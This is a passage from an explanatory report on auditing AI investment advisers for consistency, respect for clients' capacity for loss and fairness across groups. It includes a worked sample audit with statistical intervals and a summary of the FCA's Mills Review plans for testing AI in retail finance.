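Next, the auditor changes one fact about a client, keeps everything else the same, and records how much the recommended stock share changes. With a fixed-rule robo-adviser, the auditor can test every possibility. The invented robo-adviser that scored Lena 17 out of 30 has three questions about willingness to take risk, with 11, 4 and 4 possible answers, which makes 176 possible sets of answers. In 30 of them (17%), moving the 0 to 10 rating by one point changes the risk class, which shifts the stock share by 30 percentage points if the client has ample capacity for loss.

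An auditor cannot test a language model on every possible client, since even ten facts with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations. The auditor has to test a sample, which can miss combinations that matter, such as debts that are dangerous only if the client's job is insecure.

A regulator could analyse such a sample with the surrogate models that Ross and Lo used. Ross and Lo warn against relying on their concentration measure when the surrogate predicts the advice poorly, because the surrogate then hasn't captured how the adviser decides. They also point out that this kind of fault in an adviser is hard to spot by reading individual recommendations, since each one can sound sensible and mention the client's circumstances.

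### Repeated and conflicting answers

Firms often test an adviser on invented clients and check that the bolder ones get more stocks. Bakshi and colleagues note that an adviser can do well on such a test by overreacting to the client's answer about risk. They propose giving the adviser two such answers from the same real person and measuring how much its advice changes. The pairs of answers can come from a public survey or from the firm's own returning clients.

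The swing alone doesn't show whether the adviser reacted to a slip or to a real change of mind. To find out, the auditor can reuse the scripted replies from the clarifying-question test, in which some clients say the new answer was a mistake and others confirm it.

The auditor should also present clients like Lena, whose self-reports and lottery choices conflict. Suppose an agent recommends 77% in stocks when both scores are bold and 31% when both are cautious. If it recommends 68% for a client with a bold self-report and cautious lottery choices, the weight it gives to the self-report is

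(68 − 31) / (77 − 31) = 0.80

The auditor then swaps the scores, so that the client has a cautious self-report and bold lottery choices. An agent that always gives the self-report a weight of 0.80 would now recommend about 40%. One that always follows the more cautious score would recommend 31% before and after the swap. If the recommendation depends on which score appears first in the description, the agent has no consistent rule. This test shows how an agent handles conflicting scores, including whether it asks the client about the conflict, but not whether its approach is right.

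For an agent that trades, the auditor should run these tests in a simulated account and measure what it buys.

### Does capacity for loss ever change the advice?

To test capacity for loss, the auditor describes each client to the agent twice. In one version, the client does not need her €100,000 for twenty years. In the other, she needs €90,000 of it in two years to buy a flat. Under the earlier assumptions, this limits her to 25% in stocks, so any higher recommendation is a breach.

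The clients in this test have to be willing to take a lot of risk. A cautious client who wants only 20% in stocks would be under the ceiling anyway, so an agent that ignored capacity would pass.

If the auditor tests 200 such clients and finds no breaches, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clients tested, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clients with no breaches. The auditor should also vary how the client mentions the flat, because an agent may respect a line labelled "money needed in two years" but miss the same fact in the middle of a long chat.

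### Comparing groups and following real clients

An agent can do well on average and still serve some clients badly, so the auditor should compare groups of clients on the agent's error rates and the stability of its advice, as well as on how much it tells them to hold in stocks. To check for gender bias, the auditor can change the gender label in a prompt and keep everything else the same. The audit should also include prompts written by real people, because men and women describe themselves differently.

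Auditors who compare many groups will find some differences by chance. Among 20 comparisons with no real difference, we would expect about one to look significant at the 5% level. Auditors should therefore choose the main comparisons in advance and repeat any surprising result with new clients. Groups can also be missing from the data, as the poorest households were in the study by Bakshi and colleagues.

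The firm has to follow real clients through a market fall to learn how they cope with their portfolios, because none of these tests shows that. It should record how many sold, how many lost more than they had said they could accept, and how many complained. These counts should include clients who closed their accounts, since they may be the ones it served worst.

A firm that kept everyone in cash would have no panic sellers, so it should also report the gains its clients missed. Some people sell because they have lost their jobs, not because they panicked. Large market falls are rare, so a new agent could operate for years before anyone saw how its clients react to one. A firm can act on some warning signs sooner. Chmiel reports that the FCA praised a provider of high-risk products for closing the accounts of customers who had borrowed money to trade.

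### A sample audit

Suppose a regulator audits a language-model adviser using 800 client profiles, each with two answers from the same person, which takes 1,600 requests. The regulator then resends the prompts for the first 200 clients, adding 400 requests, to measure how much the advice varies when the prompt is the same. The remaining tests use smaller samples, and the regulator has 300 of the firm's clients retake the questionnaire.

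| What the regulator measures | Clients | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest correlation of the questionnaire | 300 | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.67 |
| Change in stock share, same prompt twice | 200 | 2.0 points | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Swing between a person's two answers | 800 | 14.0 points | 12.6 to 15.4 |
| Swing, clients under 40 | 200 | 19.0 points | 16.0 to 22.0 |
| Swing, clients 60 and over | 250 | 10.0 points | 7.9 to 12.1 |
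| Spread of advice between clients | 800 | 28 points | 27 to 29 |
| Weight on self-report when scores conflict | 200 | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Breaches of the capacity ceiling | 200 | 23% | 18% to 29% |

The repeated prompts are the control for random variation, which is 2 points. If 40% of clients changed their answers, advice to the other 60% should move only by that amount. Advice to the clients who changed their answers must then have moved by 32 points on average to give the overall average of 14 (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 32 = 14).

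The interval for the average swing is calculated with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws 800 clients at random from the sample of 800, allowing repeats, and averages their swings. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If the swing has a standard deviation of 20 points across clients, the interval extends about 1.96 × 20 / √800, or 1.4 points, on either side of the average. With 100 clients, it would extend 3.9 points, so the regulator would need many more than 100 to compare firms.

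The report should also give the number of clients with large changes, which an average can hide. In the study by Bakshi and colleagues, the recommended stock share moved by at least 20 points for between 23% and 35% of households, depending on the model. The report should record the model version, the date, the exact prompts, the source of the profiles, any unreadable replies and any mistakes. Bakshi and colleagues, for example, had to discard a run of 7,182 requests because a data file stored ratings of 0 to 10 as 1 to 11, which made every client look one point bolder.

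The computing is cheap. The main audit and its checks used 47,264 requests and cost about $98, or roughly a fifth of a cent per request. At that price, even 4,000 requests would cost about $8. An agent that holds long conversations or runs a simulated account would cost more to test, and retesting real clients would probably cost more still.

### Where to set the pass mark

Most of these tests have no agreed pass mark. Suitability rules don't give one, and experts disagree about how reliable risk answers are and therefore how far advice should follow them. A regulator also has to choose between two kinds of error. For example, if it demands a very small swing, firms will build agents that ignore clients who have really changed their minds.

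Some limits are easier to set. No agent should exceed a ceiling based on what a client can afford to lose, so the regulator can ask for zero breaches in a large sample. The adviser in the sample audit clearly fails that test.

The regulator could use the questionnaire's reliability to set a limit on the swing. If the reliability is 0.60 and clients' circumstances explain 21% of the variation in answers, as they did in the American survey, the discount formula gives λ = (0.60 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or 0.49. If the adviser currently takes answers at face value, proper discounting would cut its swing from 14 points to about 7. Because the reliability is uncertain, the reduced swing could be anywhere from about 5.5 to 8 points. A limit of 10 would leave some room for error, and the adviser would fail because the whole interval for its swing is above 10. If the interval included 10, the regulator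 should test more clients before deciding.

A limit on the swing only makes sense alongside a test of whether the agent responds when it should. Bakshi and colleagues set three conditions before they tested a clarifying question. The question had to reduce the unwanted change after a mistake, preserve at least 80% of the response to a deliberate change, and shift advice by less than 3 points for clients who hadn't changed their answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed the last condition because the interval around its average shift of 2.8 points reached 3.5.

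A regulator could have firms report their results for a year before it limits how strongly an agent may react to a client's risk answer, then set the limit and explain its reasoning. Among American households, a one-level difference in the risk answer goes with a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share of financial assets held in stocks, and the seven models reacted 1.9 to 2.7 times as strongly. However, many households rarely adjust their portfolios, so their holdings are a poor standard for good advice. An average of current AI advisers would be no better, since all of them might overreact.

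### Can a test work without a correct answer?

Ross and Lo accept that nobody can prove which portfolio is right for a client, but argue that an auditor can still examine what the advice responds to. Reasonable advisers might give Lena 50% or 70% in stocks, and an audit can't choose between the two. It can catch faults that reasonable advisers would avoid, such as giving her 77% one day and 45% the next because she ticked a neighbouring box by mistake, or letting her risk the deposit for a flat.

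Firms could also tune their agents to a published test. Bakshi and colleagues released their code and all 77,014 replies, which lets others check the work but also shows developers what to prepare for. A regulator can publish the method, keep the client profiles secret and draw new ones for each test. It can also reword the prompts and still compare results, because three rewordings in the study changed a model's swing by only −1.4 to +2.5 points, compared with a swing of 12 to 20 points.

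A model can change after it has passed the audit. In his July 2026 review, Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models since late 2025. A firm should therefore repeat a short version of the audit whenever its model, prompts or data sources change, and at regular intervals in case a supplier changes something without telling the firm. Using the same 200 clients each time makes small changes easier to detect, but the firm should occasionally add new clients to check that it hasn't just tuned the agent to the old ones.

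Finally, advice can be stable but wrong. The other tests would catch an agent that recommended 50% in stocks to everyone, since it would have a spread of zero, breach the capacity ceiling for every client in that test, and ignore clients who had deliberately changed their minds. But an agent that recommended 15 percentage points too little in stocks to everyone could pass all of those tests. To catch it, the regulator would have to compare the agent's advice with other firms' advice for the same clients and ask the agent's firm to justify the difference.

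### Who should run the tests?

The firm is in the best position to test its agent often because it knows when the model changes, can ask its clients to answer its questions again, and can follow them for years. In 2011, the FSA's *Our letter to wealth management firms* suggested that firms check suitability by sampling a meaningful number of client files. A firm could extend this check by running simulated clients through its agent. But a firm has an interest in passing its own test, and Dinsmore's *Observations from Examinations of Advisers who Provide Electronic Investment Advice* reports that the SEC found some robo-advisers weren't testing their platforms' advice against clients' objectives.

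An outside auditor has less reason to overlook a bad result, though the firm usually pays for the audit. Section 166 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act already lets the FCA get an independent view of activities that cause it concern, as The NPA (2026) notes. This power is better suited to reviewing a firm already under suspicion than to routinely checking every agent.

Only the supervisor can readily test every firm with the same secret clients and compare the results. It can also notice when many firms' agents shift in the same direction after an update to a model they share. But its staff is limited, and firms may advertise a passed test as official approval.

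These strengths suggest dividing the work. Firms would run the full audit and report it in a standard format, and the supervisor would repeat part of it with its own clients. If the results differed by more than chance could explain, the supervisor would send in an outside auditor. Companies that sell risk-profiling tools also want firms to show their reasoning. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, one of these companies, told International Adviser, in *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, that firms will need "auditable suitability logic" as AI moves from recommending to acting. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but any firm that wants to defend its agent's decisions would need such logic.

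### The Mills Review and the FCA's plans

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) draws on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Three of its seven recommendations to the FCA directly concern testing.

Mills recommends that the FCA strengthen its expectations of firms, including continued testing once an AI system is in use and controls that detect when the system goes outside its expected bounds. He argues that a single check before launch doesn't always deal well with problems such as a gradual change in a model's behaviour.

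He also wants the FCA's AI Lab to assess models itself instead of relying only on what firms and developers say about them. The lab would publish what it learned but wouldn't certify models, so no firm could say the regulator had approved its model.

The third proposal is for the FCA to use AI in its own supervision. Its systems would look for patterns across firms in near real time, using structured data that firms would have to supply. People would remain responsible for decisions. The systems could detect, for example, that cautious clients at ten firms had moved into riskier portfolios in the same week. Each firm on its own might see only a small change and ignore it.

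In a speech on 19 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that the regulator was building six of the review's seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). EconoTimes also reports that the FCA plans to test how firms use AI, but gives no details. Rusu also wants firms to report serious AI failures and near misses, which would help the FCA decide what to test for.

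Firms can already test AI tools with the FCA's support through the AI Lab's live testing service, which also gives the FCA information about how the tools behave, as Brusnahan explains in *FCA backs artificial intelligence with live testing service*. Because firms choose to take part, the service may miss the agents that most need checking. The FCA has also published examples of firms' AI practices, which cover testing results across different groups of customers but introduce no new requirements.

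General-purpose chatbots are a bigger gap because the FCA says they fall outside its remit. For now, it is asking their providers for clear disclaimers. In a July survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were considering it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. Outsiders can test these chatbots without waiting for a regulator, as Bakshi and colleagues did with seven models, but they can't make a provider fix the problems they find.
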